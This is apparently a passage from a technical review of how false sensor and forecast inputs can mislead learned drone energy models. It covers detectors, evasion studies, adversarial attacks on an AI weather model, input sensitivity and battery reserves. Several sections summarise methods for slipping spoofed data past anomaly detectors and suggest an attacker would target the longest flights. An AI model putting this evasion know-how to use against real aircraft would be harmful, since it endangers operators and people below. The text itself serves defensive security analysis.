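| Mass | Operator's entry | Inferred from the flight-bag tests | Scales, power needed to hover |
| Forecast wind | Weather service | Simulated attack on an AI forecast | Other providers, ground station, wind measured in flight |

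### Checks that physics provides

Some of these checks need only a short calculation. Near sea level, air pressure falls by about 12 pascals for each metre of height, so a pressure reading that is 1 kPa too high implies an altitude about 80 m too low. Comparing that altitude with a satellite receiver's, or with the known height of the take-off site, would reveal the error.

A short hover before departure would reveal a false mass, because hover power rises roughly in proportion to mass^1.5. A multirotor that is 10% heavier than the value in its planner draws about 15% more power than expected.

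In the running example, the difference between airspeed and ground speed reveals the 5 m/s headwind within seconds, even if the weather service reported calm air.

The software has to compare predicted and measured energy per kilometre here, because the drone draws 400 watts in both cases and comparing power would not work. The first kilometre takes 11.1 Wh, against the planner's estimate of 7.4 Wh. If the drone turns back at that point, it has the wind behind it and needs another 5.6 Wh, so it gets home on about 17 Wh in total.

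An alarm that reacts only to high consumption can miss a false wind input on a round trip. Suppose the drone flies 3 km out and 3 km back, and the planner's wind input is zero, but the drone has a 5 m/s tailwind on the way out. The outward leg takes 16.7 Wh instead of 22.2 Wh, so the flight seems to be going well. The leg home then takes 33.3 Wh, for a total of 50 Wh instead of 44 Wh. Unexpectedly low consumption should therefore also count as a warning.

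### Forecasts and other data from the ground

Before take-off, the planner has no ground speed or hover power to measure, so it must rely on data from elsewhere. Sharifi and colleagues describe drone-traffic services that supply wind fields, terrain and traffic over the internet. An attacker could put false data into a flight plan by stealing an account credential, redirecting a connection or compromising the provider. An outdated forecast can do the same harm.

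Many drone systems accept data from any encrypted web connection. Encryption protects data in transit, but not against a provider that sends false data. Sharifi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing data from different providers as well as checking signatures. If the software cannot verify the data, they want it to apply conservative flight limits or return the drone to base.

Drones can also share weather reports. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) discusses a compromised drone that reports false weather to make others change course. Comparing its reports with those of other drones can expose it, but only if enough uncompromised drones are nearby. Authentication would stop an outsider from impersonating a trusted drone.

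A false forecast may also come from false measurements. Imgrund and colleagues tested this in simulation on GenCast, Google's AI weather model. Their attacker knew the model fully and controlled the data from one of about a hundred weather satellites. The attacker added noise to the model's starting data, a global grid of more than five million values. The noise never exceeded 0.25% of the normal uncertainty in those data, which the researchers regard as a cautious estimate of one satellite's influence.

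The largest permitted noise raised the two-day wind forecast at 100 populated places by an average of 30.7 m/s. Noise of about 0.08% was enough to produce a forecast of extreme wind. The attack could also hide real weather, as in a forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, where it removed all the rain from the target region. Attempts to detect the altered data succeeded less than 3.1% of the time, even under ideal conditions.

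This result weakens the view that only the inputs need protecting. The damage comes from the network's extreme response to tiny changes in its inputs, and no weather service could verify its data to a fraction of a per cent of their normal uncertainty. The wind-power network for Germany showed the same weakness, and it also took a large map of values as input.

A drone operator can notice the false forecast more easily than the weather service can. The forecast that reaches the planner is wrong by tens of metres per second, which a wind gauge at the take-off site would show. The attack was also on a two-day forecast with grid cells up to about 100 km wide, whereas a drone usually needs the local wind for the next hour. A shift of only 3 m/s in the forecast would be much harder to detect.

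### How detectors work

A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not that the readings in it are true. A drone with a spoofed GPS receiver will send the false position with a valid signature. To catch that, software has to compare each reading with a prediction based on the drone's other data.

The difference between the measured and predicted values is the residual, r. The simplest detector raises an alarm when |r| exceeds a threshold. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, also adds up small differences over time:

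S_new = max(0, S_old + |r| − b)

Here b is an allowance for normal error, and the alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. Suppose a drone's wind readings always differ from the predicted wind by 0.6 m/s. A simple detector with a threshold of 1 m/s never reacts. A CUSUM detector with b = 0.3 and a threshold of 2 adds 0.3 to S at each reading and raises the alarm on the seventh. Neither detector catches an attacker who keeps the difference at 0.3 m/s or less.

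The planner can use that limit to choose τ, because any lasting false wind must stay within 0.3 m/s of the prediction. The limit holds only if the prediction is accurate and the attacker cannot influence it, and either condition can fail.

### When the prediction is wrong

Garrett and Gerdes (2020), in *On the Efficacy of Model-Based Attack Detectors for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested whether detectors need an accurate prediction. They simulated attacks on a small fixed-wing drone flying in a circle and measured each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is set so that the proportion of attacks it misses equals the proportion of normal data it wrongly flags. The table shows the results at 25 readings per second.

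| Condition | Simple detector | CUSUM detector |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Steady wind | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| Sensor noise | 13.2% | 1.1% |
| Aircraft model scaled to 90% of its correct values | 12.2% | 24.6% |

A wind of 2.5 m/s in each of three directions made attacks harder for the CUSUM detector to find but slightly easier for the simple detector, so the study does not show that wind hides attacks in general. Garrett and Gerdes did not test gusts, which would probably cause more trouble than a steady wind.

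The error in the aircraft model made both detectors much worse. With it, the CUSUM detector missed about a quarter of attacks and raised false alarms on about a quarter of normal data. Protecting the inputs therefore still requires a good model of the aircraft. A planner that checks energy per kilometre would need one too, because it compares measured consumption with its own flight-performance model's predictions.

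### When the attacker can shift the prediction

In *Towards the Security of AI-enabled UAV Anomaly Detection*, Raja, Jia and Yuan attacked a neural detector that predicts a drone's roll angle (its sideways tilt) from recent readings of ten quantities, including the roll angle itself. A false reading just within the detection threshold shifts the next prediction, so a larger false reading can then also stay within the threshold.

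In simulation, the attack moved the reported roll by 26° in two seconds and 46° in 29 seconds without triggering an alarm. Beyond that, the other nine inputs kept the prediction too far from the false reading, so the attack failed. Raja and colleagues suggest giving those inputs more weight. For wind, this means a detector should not base its prediction mainly on the same weather provider's earlier reports.

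Retraining on attacks can degrade a detector as much as it degrades a performance model. In *Security Analysis against Spoofing Attacks for Distributed UAVs*, Kim, Nalluri and colleagues trained a network to predict a simulated drone's next position and treated any error above 1 m as a sign of false data. Retraining raised the average error from 0.33 to 0.93 m and cut accuracy from 95.7% to 64.6%. The retrained detector would presumably raise false alarms on about a third of normal readings.

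Richeson and colleagues had more success with a different design. They recorded their small drone in normal flight and under attack, then used three standard gradient attacks to alter the records so that detectors would misclassify them. Four common types of detector lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on average, while the team's detector lost only about 3. Their detector combines two neural networks, is trained only on normal flights, and uses both flight data and wireless traffic.

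Without an attack, the new detector was less accurate, at 94.5% compared with 98.9% for the best of the others. Under the most damaging attack, it was still right 90% of the time, while the best of the others fell to 76%. The main limitation is that the researchers altered recorded data. In a real flight, false readings change how the drone moves, which changes the next readings, and an attacker has to keep all of this looking normal.

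### Attacks during flight

Asif, Veksler and colleagues ran this harder kind of test in *SLEIGHT*. Their attacker rewrites navigation messages between the autopilot and another computer that directs the mission. The attacker cannot see the detector, so the method trains a separate model of normal data on recordings of similar flights. At each step, it makes the largest change that this model accepts, or no change if none would pass. The attack can alter satellite and barometric altitude together so that they still agree.

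Asif and colleagues tested the attack in simulated flights, some of which used real flight-control hardware. Two of their four detectors also check whether the control signals and motors match the sensor readings. The attack avoided triggering one of these more than 95% of the time and the other more than 90% of the time. It moved single drones up to about 11 m off course and drones in a swarm more than 60 m.

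In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024) attacked the state estimator, the software that combines sensor readings into a best estimate of position and speed. They trained one network to imitate the estimator from its observed inputs and outputs, then another to produce false satellite readings that the imitation would accept.

In simulation, one version of the attack moved the drone 24 m off a circular route without triggering either of two detectors. A more aggressive version moved it 77 m before the stricter detector reacted. Against that detector, the best of six simple attacks, such as adding a slowly growing offset, moved the drone only 0.11 m. In an indoor test, a real quadrotor drifted about 1 m before the researchers stopped the flight near a safety net. For that test, they replaced satellite positions with a camera-based tracking system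 and ran the attack inside the drone's own flight software.

Even a successful alarm may come too late to save the aircraft. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) reports emulated flights in which random values replaced sensor readings. The drone's failsafe reacted in 27% of cases, and the drone crashed in all of them. When the readings stopped, the drone always crashed and the failsafe never reacted. Planning software has a much easier task before take-off because it can keep the drone on the ground, but an attacker could exploit this to stop deliveries.

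### How much the evasion studies matter for energy

People who favour protecting the inputs have good replies to these studies. Asif and colleagues assume that message signing is turned off. If it were on, their attacker would need a secret key or control of a trusted computer. The attack on the state estimator requires access to software on the drone, and someone with that access might be able to change the energy prediction directly. Both studies are better evidence that detectors need to be combined with message signing and secure software than that protecting inputs is futile.

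The hidden errors also add little to energy use. At 15 m/s and 400 watts, a drone uses 0.08 Wh to fly 11 m and about 0.6 Wh to fly 77 m. Drift of that size could be dangerous near a building or another aircraft, but it would rarely empty a battery.

A hidden error in the wind could have a much larger effect. If an attacker makes a 5 m/s headwind appear to be 4 m/s, the predicted energy for the example flight falls from 67 to 61 Wh. The evasion studies measure how far a drone strays, so they do not show how large a wind error could get past its checks.

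Forecasts from different weather providers disagree even when no one has tampered with them, which also limits what comparing them can detect. An alarm threshold smaller than their usual disagreement would cause frequent false alarms. Before take-off, a planner therefore cannot reliably detect a change as small as the 0.5 m/s used in the wind-power attacks, so it has to allow for that error in its energy budget.

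False inputs that agree with each other are a harder problem. Sharifi and colleagues warn that checks between sensors fail when an attacker makes all the inputs consistent. In the running example, an attacker who falsified both the forecast and the ground speed could make the flight look normal while the drone fell further behind its planned position. A camera that tracks the ground would still reveal the true speed, but many low-cost drones lack the extra sensors for this check.

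### Guidance for operators

Drone operators have had little specific guidance on these risks. ASSURE's *Illustrate the Need for UAS Cybersecurity Oversight & Risk Management* (2025), a report by researchers at three US universities for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found no established framework for drone cybersecurity. It calls general frameworks necessary but insufficient, because they do not single out attacks through sensors and other links to the physical world. The report offers a first catalogue of attacks, remedies and tools, but this catalogue is not FAA policy. Sharifi and colleagues add that the US plan for managing drone traffic has no standard way to verify data from cloud services.

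European guidance for electronic flight bags in crewed aircraft is more concrete. According to the passage that Pen Test Partners cited to Airbus, performance software should check the integrity of its database files before it calculates anything, and can do this once at start-up. A drone operator could ask a software supplier for the same check on the aircraft data and the network's weights. Weather data would need a new check with every update.

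## Which inputs matter most, and whether a network makes false inputs worse

False inputs that pass every check still reach the flight-performance model. How much harm they do there depends partly on the physics of flight and partly on the model. Write f for the aircraft's true performance and g for the network's prediction. If the true input is x and the false one x′, the total error is

g(x′) − f(x) = [f(x′) − f(x)] + [g(x′) − f(x′)]

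The physical part, f(x′) − f(x), is the difference between what the aircraft needs in the reported conditions and what it needs in the real ones. Any accurate model has this error. The network part, g(x′) − f(x′), is the error the network would make even if the false report were true.

In the running example, the flight needs 66.7 Wh against a 5 m/s headwind and would need 44.4 Wh in calm air. Suppose someone falsely reports calm air and a network predicts 42.4 Wh. The prediction is 24.3 Wh too low. The false wind report accounts for 22.3 Wh of this, which even an exact model would get wrong, and the network's own error adds 2 Wh. If the network had predicted 46.4 Wh instead, its error would have made the underestimate 2 Wh smaller. An attacker who wants to exploit the network's error therefore has to find a false input for which both errors are in the same direction.

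The four views address different parts of the error. Adversarial retraining tries to push the whole error towards zero, but it dulls the model's response to real changes. Physics rules and proven bounds act only on the network part. Protecting the inputs keeps x′ close to x, which shrinks the physical part and leaves an attacker a smaller range of inputs in which to find a network mistake. In *Cyber Attack Vulnerabilities Analysis for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Kim, Wampler and colleagues make a similar distinction for autopilots, between attacks that stop the computer from behaving as programmed and attacks in which it works as programmed on corrupted data.

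### How far physics alone moves the prediction

An aircraft in level cruise uses parasite power to push its body through the air and induced power to stay up. Body drag is proportional to air density ρ and the square of airspeed V, and power is drag times speed, so parasite power is proportional to ρV³. Induced power grows with the square of the weight W and falls as the aircraft flies faster or the air gets denser. Together they give

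P = aρV³ + bW²/(ρV)

where a and b are constants of the aircraft.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. For a sum like this, it is the average of the input's exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. With 60% parasite and 40% induced power, the elasticities are:

- airspeed: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−1) = 1.4
- weight: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8
- density: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

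The ideal power of a hovering multirotor is W^1.5/√(2ρA), where W is weight, ρ is air density and A is the total area of the rotors. The elasticity is therefore 1.5 for weight and −0.5 for density. At a given pressure, density is inversely proportional to absolute temperature, so a 10 K error near 288 K (15 °C) changes density by about 3.5% and hover power by about 1.7%. In the cruise example, the same error changes power by only 0.7%, in the opposite direction, because thinner air reduces the power needed to overcome body drag by more than it increases induced power.

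The 60/40 split suits a fairly fast aircraft. At the speed that needs the least power, the induced share is 75%, so the elasticity is zero for airspeed, 1.5 for weight and −0.5 for density. The weight and density figures match those for hover. *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes induced power as the largest contributor to rotor power in small rotary-wing drones, with airframe drag also significant. A slow delivery multirotor is therefore probably closer to the hover figures, so a false weight matters more for it than the cruise example suggests.

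Flight measurements agree. Rodrigues, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *Drone flight data reveal energy and greenhouse gas emissions savings*, fitted the hover formula to 120 flights of a small quadcopter, the DJI Matrice 100. For cruise they got

P = 68.9 · m^1.5/√ρ + 16.8

with the mass m in kilograms and the power in watts. At a density of 1.2 kg/m³, a 3.7 kg drone draws 464 W, and the same drone with a 0.5 kg package draws 558 W. An operator who forgets to enter the package, or an attacker who deletes it, makes the predicted power 17% too low.

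### Why wind dominates range

Wind affects range mainly through flight time. An aircraft holding airspeed V against a headwind h uses the same power P as in still air, but its ground speed falls to V − h, so its energy use per kilometre is proportional to P/(V − h). If the airspeed is 20 m/s and a headwind of 8 m/s is falsely reported as 4 m/s, the planned ground speed is 16 m/s but the actual ground speed is 12 m/s. Each kilometre then takes a third more energy than planned.

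The table compares this with other false inputs for the same flight, using the 60/40 split. It also gives hover power where the ideal formula applies.

| False input | Predicted cruise energy | Predicted hover power |
|---|---|---|
| Headwind of 8 m/s reported as 4 m/s | 25% too low | – |
| Weight 10% too low | 8% too low | 15% too low |
| Airspeed 5% too low | 2% too high | – |
| Air temperature 10 K too low | 0.7% too high | 1.7% too low |

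Airspeed has the highest elasticity for power, but a false airspeed hardly changes the calculated energy because the planner calculates both a lower power and a longer flight. These two errors nearly cancel.

A false wind input does more damage at low ground speed, so a slow drone flying into a strong headwind is the most vulnerable. An error of 1 m/s changes the predicted energy per kilometre by about 8% at a ground speed of 12 m/s, and by about 25% at 4 m/s.

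However, this assumes that the aircraft holds its airspeed, but many multirotors hold a set ground speed and fly faster through the air in a headwind. If the aircraft in the example held 12 m/s over the ground, the planner would get the flight time right. Its only error would be to calculate the power for an airspeed of 16 m/s when the true airspeed was 20 m/s, and its prediction would be 19% too low instead of 25%.

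For slower multirotors, the effect can almost disappear. Rodrigues and colleagues flew at ground speeds from 4 to 12 m/s in winds of about 1 to 8 m/s. Neither ground speed nor wind changed average power much, and median power differed by about 5% between the slowest and fastest flights. In tests with another small quadcopter, at no more than 5 m/s, *Autonomous Recharging and Flight Mission Planning for Battery-operated Autonomous Drones* (2017) concludes that flying into a headwind probably saves energy.

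Wind has the largest effect on range for aircraft that hold their airspeed, including a multirotor already at top speed, which can't speed up to offset a stronger headwind. For a slow multirotor with power to spare, payload may well matter more than wind.

### Which inputs learned energy models respond to

Published rankings of the inputs to learned models mostly concern power, and they put payload first. *A Comparative Study on Energy Consumption Models for Drones* trained an LSTM that takes 21 inputs over ten time steps, then varied the payload from 0 to 750 g, the speed from 4 to 12 m/s and the altitude from 25 to 100 m. Payload changed the predicted power most, followed by speed, then altitude. Higher speeds lowered the prediction.

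A simple regression in the same study indicates the sizes involved:

P = 251.7 − 2.595V + 0.197m

Here m is the payload, apparently in grams. Increasing the payload from 0 to 750 g adds 148 W, while increasing the speed from 4 to 12 m/s reduces power by 21 W.

Wind speed and wind angle were among the LSTM's inputs, but the researchers didn't vary them, so the ranking omits wind, which may be the easiest input for an attacker to falsify. The effect sizes also depend on the ranges tested. Few attackers could hide a 750 g payload error on a small drone, since the first hover would reveal it.

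In *Comparison Study of Machine Learning Techniques to Predict Flight Energy Consumption*, Selje, Rubio and colleagues predicted energy per metre from wind speed, wind angle, heading and ground speed, and found that ground speed correlated most strongly with the output. But they calculated energy per metre by dividing power by ground speed, so some correlation was inevitable. They also trained only on samples between 3.7 and 4.3 m/s, so little can be inferred about how a model would respond to a large false input.

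Dai, Zhang and Low (2022), in *Data-Efficient Modeling for Precise Power Consumption Estimation of Quadrotor Operations*, used 15 inputs, including two components of wind. Only vertical acceleration had a clear linear correlation with power. This makes sense because a drone needs more thrust to accelerate upwards, but these brief changes in power matter much less to the energy used over a whole flight.

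Choudhry and colleagues' network has no wind input. It predicts power from airspeed, vertical speed, pitch angle, air density and payload, and a separate flight simulation converts the wind into airspeeds. A false wind therefore reaches the network only as a slightly different airspeed, usually still within the normal range. If the simulated drone also takes the wrong time to cover the route, that error arises outside the network, so improving the network would not remove it.

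Even a ranking that includes every input can mislead, because researchers measure importance in different ways. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (2026), which concerns crewed aircraft, compares three measures. The first is how much an input helps a random forest sort its training data. The second is how much accuracy the trained model loses when the input's values are shuffled between examples. The third is how much accuracy the model loses when it is retrained without the input.

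Suppose a model receives wind, airspeed and ground speed. Removing wind and retraining the model may barely increase its error, because the retrained model can estimate wind from the other two inputs. Shuffling the wind values without retraining can still increase the error a lot if the original model relies on them. For security, shuffling is the better guide, because an attacker also gives wrong values to a model that is already trained. But shuffling measures the average error caused by random values, not the largest error an attacker could cause deliberately.

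Most of these rankings also come from the same Matrice 100 recordings. *In-flight positional and energy use data set of a DJI Matrice 100* describes 209 flights, totalling 10 hours and 45 minutes and about 65 km. Agreement between models trained on these flights is weak evidence about other drones, especially fixed-wing aircraft.

### How much a crafted change gains over noise

A drone maker who tests a model with noisy inputs will want to know how much worse a deliberate attack could be. For a linear model with n inputs, coefficients w₁ to wₙ and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that an attacker can cause in the output is, as before,

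ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, many of the changes cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) movement is

ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The crafted change moves the output at most √n times as far as a typical random one, and reaches that limit when all the coefficients are the same size. In the linear planner from earlier, with coefficients of 6 and −1, the crafted change moves the output by 7 Wh and a random one typically by √37, or about 6.1 Wh, so choosing the signs increases the effect by only 15%.

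| Model input | Number of inputs | Largest advantage over noise |
|---|---|---|
| Five flight and weather readings | 5 | 2.2 |
| 21 readings over 10 time steps | 210 | 14 |
| A longer window of sensor history | 1,000 | 32 |
| Wind maps in the German power forecast | 42,500 | 206 |
| A 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 388 |

A result from image recognition is therefore a poor guide to a small energy model. With five inputs, random signs match the attacker's choice once in 32 tries on average, so a thorough noise test will soon find the worst case. A noise test on a model with 1,000 inputs almost certainly won't find it. This is consistent with the result for the wind-power network that used maps, which random noise did not harm.

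The attacker's advantage depends on how many inputs they can change independently. If one weather station supplies the wind and someone adds 1 m/s to its readings, all ten time steps in an LSTM's window shift together, so this counts as one independent change. To get the advantage for 210 inputs, the attacker would have to alter every value in the sensor history separately.

The square-root rule compares the effect of a crafted change with the effect of noise, and that ratio is exactly the same for a linear equation derived from physics as for a linear network. The rule therefore doesn't show whether a network makes false inputs worse than a physics equation would. The error the network itself adds depends on how far it departs from the true relation, and even a model with few inputs can depart from it sharply.

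### How a small model can still go wrong

Suppose the linear planner E = 190 + 6h − p gives the true energy, and a developer has data for every whole metre per second of headwind. A network fitted to these data learns E + 3 sin(2πh). The sine term is zero at every whole number, so the network matches the data exactly. Between those points it is wrong by up to 3 Wh, and its slope reaches about 25 Wh per m/s, compared with a true slope of 6.

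If the real headwind is 5 m/s and the pressure is 100 kPa, the flight needs 120 Wh. An attacker who reports a headwind of 4.75 m/s lowers the true relation's estimate by 1.5 Wh. The network's ripple lowers it by another 3 Wh, which triples the error from 1.5 to 4.5 Wh. A report of 1.75 m/s lowers the true relation's estimate by 19.5 Wh, and the ripple still adds only 3 Wh to the error.

This holds more generally because the network part can't exceed the network's largest error in the permitted range, whereas the physical part usually keeps growing as the false wind gets further from the true wind. Fixing the network therefore matters most for small false inputs. Sensor checks are also most likely to miss these, which is a good argument for improving both the network and the checks.

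Real models show signs of such ripples. Ben Braiek and colleagues' anti-icing network, with eight inputs and 90 recorded conditions, broke its rules after very small changes to its inputs. Hashemi's trajectory predictors had a 100% fooling rate with only five inputs, but that figure mixes the physical part with the network part. The best single model that Dai and colleagues tested for the Matrice 100, a gradient-boosted tree model, had an average error of 3.4% on training data and 13.4% on test data. This gap means the model fitted details of its training samples that don't carry over to others nearby.

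When Dai and colleagues combined two kinds of tree model in the same study, the error in instantaneous power had a standard deviation of 56.7 W, but most of it cancelled over a whole ordinary flight. In 83% of flights, the error in total energy was within 2,000 joules, less than half a per cent of the battery's capacity. A false wind report that lasts for the whole flight pushes the energy estimate in the same direction throughout, so an operator can't count on the errors cancelling.

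### What crafted changes did to an airfoil network

*Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest aerodynamic test, an attack on a physics-informed network that predicts air pressure over the surface of a wing section. The network has 16 inputs: two coordinates for the point of interest, the Mach number, the angle of attack and 12 numbers that describe the wing's shape.

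Zhang and colleagues changed only the coordinates of 200 surface points, by 3%, either in random directions or in the directions given by the gradient. They compared the predicted pressures with a conventional numerical solution for six combinations of shape and flight condition. The error was generally below 10% after random changes but almost always above 10% after gradient-directed changes, reaching 20% in some cases.

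The experiment shows that training on physical equations doesn't by itself make a network smooth. But the total error it measures includes real differences in pressure between the original and moved points, because the reference solution stayed at the original coordinates. Moving a point by 3% can change the true pressure, especially near the front of a wing, where pressure changes quickly. Zhang and colleagues deliberately didn't change the speed or angle of attack, the important inputs for a drone's energy model, because small changes to them may really alter the flow.

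The crafted changes did perhaps twice as much damage as the random ones. This is fairly close to the square-root rule, which allows a factor of 1.4 for a linear model here because the network treats each surface point separately and only two of its inputs changed.

Zhang and colleagues' test on methane molecules is better designed to separate the two parts. The network, trained on 160 examples, calculates a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Zhang and colleagues moved the atoms by about 1%, reran the reference program on the moved atoms, and compared the network's output with the new answer. The difference is the network's own error, g(x′) − f(x′). The deviations were severe, especially for gradient-directed changes. Because a methane molecule has only five atoms, and therefore 15 coordinates, this test is the clearest evidence that a model with few inputs and sparse data can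 add a large error of its own.

Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether such weakness comes from too little data and poor design or is inherent in neural networks, but one of their results suggests that training matters. They solved a two-dimensional equation with an ordinary network and with one whose weights were only partly trained, then attacked both. Under the strongest attack, the ordinary network's squared error rose to about five times its original value, while the other network's changed by 38%. Because these changes are relative, a network that starts with a large error can look robust without being more accurate under attack.

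### Tests that share flights

Any estimate of the network part depends on testing the network under conditions that weren't in its training data. Flight data make this difficult, because samples a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. If a developer scatters samples from one flight across the training and test sets, the test mostly measures how well the network fills gaps in a flight it was trained on.

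Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, used the NanoBench recordings to measure how training on data from the test flights affects a flight-dynamics model of a 27-gram quadrotor. Shulman trained two versions of the same network on 16,000 samples each. None of the first version's samples came from the 26 test flights, but a quarter of the second version's did. Everything else was the same, and Shulman repeated the training 20 times.

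Sharing flights reduced the apparent position error after one second from 0.299 to 0.262 m, or by 12.1%. However, the 95% interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 0.0735 m to an increase of 0.0011 m. Shulman had decided in advance to count the result as confirmed only if the whole interval was below zero, so the main result was not confirmed. The intervals for the reductions after half a second (17.8%) and two seconds (10.4%) excluded zero, but Shulman treats those results as secondary.

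Using the same flights for training and testing probably makes a model look more accurate than it is, by an amount that varies a lot between manoeuvres. Differences between flights accounted for 96% of the uncertainty, so more test flights would reduce it far more than more training runs. The test was deliberately harsh, because about 90% of the shared samples came from within the two-second stretches used for scoring. Shulman recommends assigning whole recordings to training or testing before cutting them into samples.

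By that standard, the 13.4% test error in Dai and colleagues' comparison may be optimistic, because they drew samples at random before dividing them into training and test sets. Choudhry and colleagues divided their data by flight and used flights on a different route only for testing. On flights similar to the training set, their best network had an energy error of 5.1%, compared with 7.4% for a physics model with five fitted constants. On the unfamiliar route, the error rose to 7.4% for the network and 9.2% for the physics model.

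The network lost slightly more accuracy than the physics model on the unfamiliar route but remained more accurate overall. This is mildly reassuring, though one new route with genuine inputs is a much easier test than an attack. The network's errors can also be compared with the effect of a false wind. At a ground speed of 12 m/s, a false wind of only 0.6 to 0.9 m/s would cause an error of 5.1% to 7.4%. If the false wind is larger and the aircraft holds its airspeed, the physical part of the error soon exceeds the network's ordinary error, and a network mistake would have to be several times larger than usual to matter as much.

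### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run the same input attack on a neural network and a physics model of the same drone and reported both parts of the error. Zhang and colleagues came close in a test on mobile phones, where a neural network chooses the direction of a radio beam. Crafted interference cut the data rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second, about the rate of a conventional method under random interference. They didn't test the conventional method against crafted interference, so the results don't show how it would perform under the same attack.

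*Quadcopter Mission Energy Prediction Using Machine Learning* (2026) compares the accuracy of three physics-based simulations, two models fitted to flight data and four that combine sources. An evaluator could give all nine the same false wind, temperature and payload.

f(x′) is hard to obtain because it is the energy the drone would have used in conditions that didn't occur. An evaluator can calculate it exactly in a simulator by training the network on simulated flights, then rerunning the simulator with the false input. A wind tunnel could provide real measurements of power, since an operator can set the airspeed to match the false report.

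With five inputs, a grid search like the one suggested for the UAS-S4 model would find each model's worst underestimate for false winds of, for example, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m/s. Running each model on the other's worst input would show whether an attack depends on a flaw in one of them. The evaluator should then repeat the test on a network that takes a wind map or a long sensor history, where, by the square-root rule, an attacker can cause much larger errors.

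Reporting both parts in watt-hours would help a manufacturer decide whether to buy better wind data or replace the network. Better wind data would help more if the network added 1 Wh to a physical error of 20 Wh, while replacing the network would help more if it added 10 Wh to a physical error of 2 Wh.

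## Whether flight-planning reserves absorb the error

Planners set aside some energy, called the reserve, to cover errors and surprises. The reserve is a good reason to think that false inputs rarely matter on short flights, whichever part of the error comes from the network, but a poor reason to think so for flights near the limit of the aircraft's range.

### From a predicted figure to a decision

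In the simplest go/no-go test, the planner approves a flight if

E_pred ≤ C − R

where E_pred is the predicted energy, C the energy in the battery and R the reserve. The drone runs out only if the flight really needs more than C. A false input therefore has to make the prediction too low by more than R before the planner approves a flight that will fail. The reserve is therefore a natural choice for the threshold δ. A smaller error still uses up some of the reserve, which leaves less for everything else that can go wrong.

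Planners also use the prediction to choose between routes or altitudes. Even without an attacker, the option with the lowest predicted energy use is often one the model has underestimated, so choosing it makes an underestimate more likely. An attacker who can falsify the wind at a single altitude could exploit this to make the planner choose that altitude.

The prediction also determines the point of no return, which is the furthest point from which the drone can still get home. Suppose it flies out at airspeed V against a headwind h, has the same wind behind it on the way back, and has enough energy to fly for a time T. The point of no return is then at a distance of

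d = T(V² − h²) / (2V)

If the planner has the wrong wind, it puts this point in the wrong place.

### One flight near the limit of range

A hypothetical drone has a 500 Wh battery with a 20% reserve, which leaves 400 Wh for the planned flight. It draws 200 W, so it can fly for two hours on that energy. At an airspeed of 20 m/s and with a reported headwind of 4 m/s, its ground speed should be 16 m/s, enough to cover 115 km in that time. The planner therefore approves a one-way flight of 115 km.

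If the headwind is really 8 m/s, the ground speed is only 12 m/s. The flight takes 2 hours 40 minutes and needs 533 Wh, a third more than planned. The battery runs out after 2 hours 30 minutes, about 7 km short of the destination.

To cover the distance in two and a half hours, the drone has to average 12.8 m/s over the ground, which it can do against a headwind of up to 7.2 m/s. The reserve therefore covers a wind error of up to 3.2 m/s. For any flight planned to use everything except the reserve, the largest error covered is the reserve's share of the battery multiplied by the planned ground speed, here 0.2 × 16 m/s. A percentage reserve therefore covers less wind error when the reported headwind is stronger. With a reported headwind of 12 m/s, the planned ground speed would be 8 m/s and the same 20% would cover an error of only 1.6 m/s.

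Shorter flights have far more protection because they end with much more charge in the battery than the reserve. The table is for the same drone and reported headwind of 4 m/s.

| Route length | Planned energy | Wind error that empties the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 104 Wh | 12.7 m/s |
| 60 km | 208 Wh | 9.3 m/s |
| 90 km | 313 Wh | 6.0 m/s |
| 115 km | 400 Wh | 3.2 m/s |

An attacker would struggle to hide an error of 9 m/s from a wind gauge at the take-off site. They would have a much better chance of bringing down a drone by targeting the longest flights on the operator's schedule.

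The reserve has to cover more than wind error. If the energy model underestimates consumption by 5% and avoiding other aircraft adds another 5%, the 115 km flight needs 441 Wh even when the wind report is correct. The remaining 59 Wh covers a wind error of only 1.9 m/s.

In this example, a false wind of 0.5 m/s, the size used in the wind-power attacks, accounts for about 13 Wh of error. The battery would run out only if the network itself also underestimated the energy needed by about 84 Wh, a fifth of its prediction. That is around four times the ordinary energy error of the best drone model tested by Choudhry and colleagues. A network with a few ordinary inputs and plenty of data seems unlikely to make an error that large, but one that reads a whole wind map might.

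### Errors before take-off and errors in flight

Before take-off, the battery reading shows how much energy the drone has but not how much the flight will need. The planner must rely on its prediction, and an error in it affects the decision to fly, the route and the payload. In flight, the drone can measure how much energy it uses per kilometre, so a planner that gives battery measurements more weight than the forecast can correct the error.

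For the 115 km flight, the plan allows 3.5 Wh per kilometre, but the drone uses 4.6 Wh. After 10 km, or about 14 minutes, it has used 46 Wh instead of 35 Wh. At that rate the whole flight would take 533 Wh, which is more than the battery holds, so the planner should already be searching for another landing site.

An imperfect battery gauge delays the warning only slightly. The gap between planned and measured use grows by about 1.2 Wh per kilometre. If the gauge can be wrong by 15 Wh, the gap exceeds that error after 13 km, and flying home from there takes another 26 Wh. With the true headwind of 8 m/s, the drone can turn back as late as 60 km from its base and still land with the full reserve, which is 47 km beyond the point where the gap exceeds the gauge error.

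The software has to recalculate the point of no return with the measured wind. The false report of 4 m/s puts that point at 69 km, and a drone that turned back there would land with 43 Wh instead of 100 Wh. Changing to the best airspeed against an 8 m/s headwind, about 21 m/s, would save less than 1% of the energy, assuming the 60/40 split between parasite and induced power used earlier.

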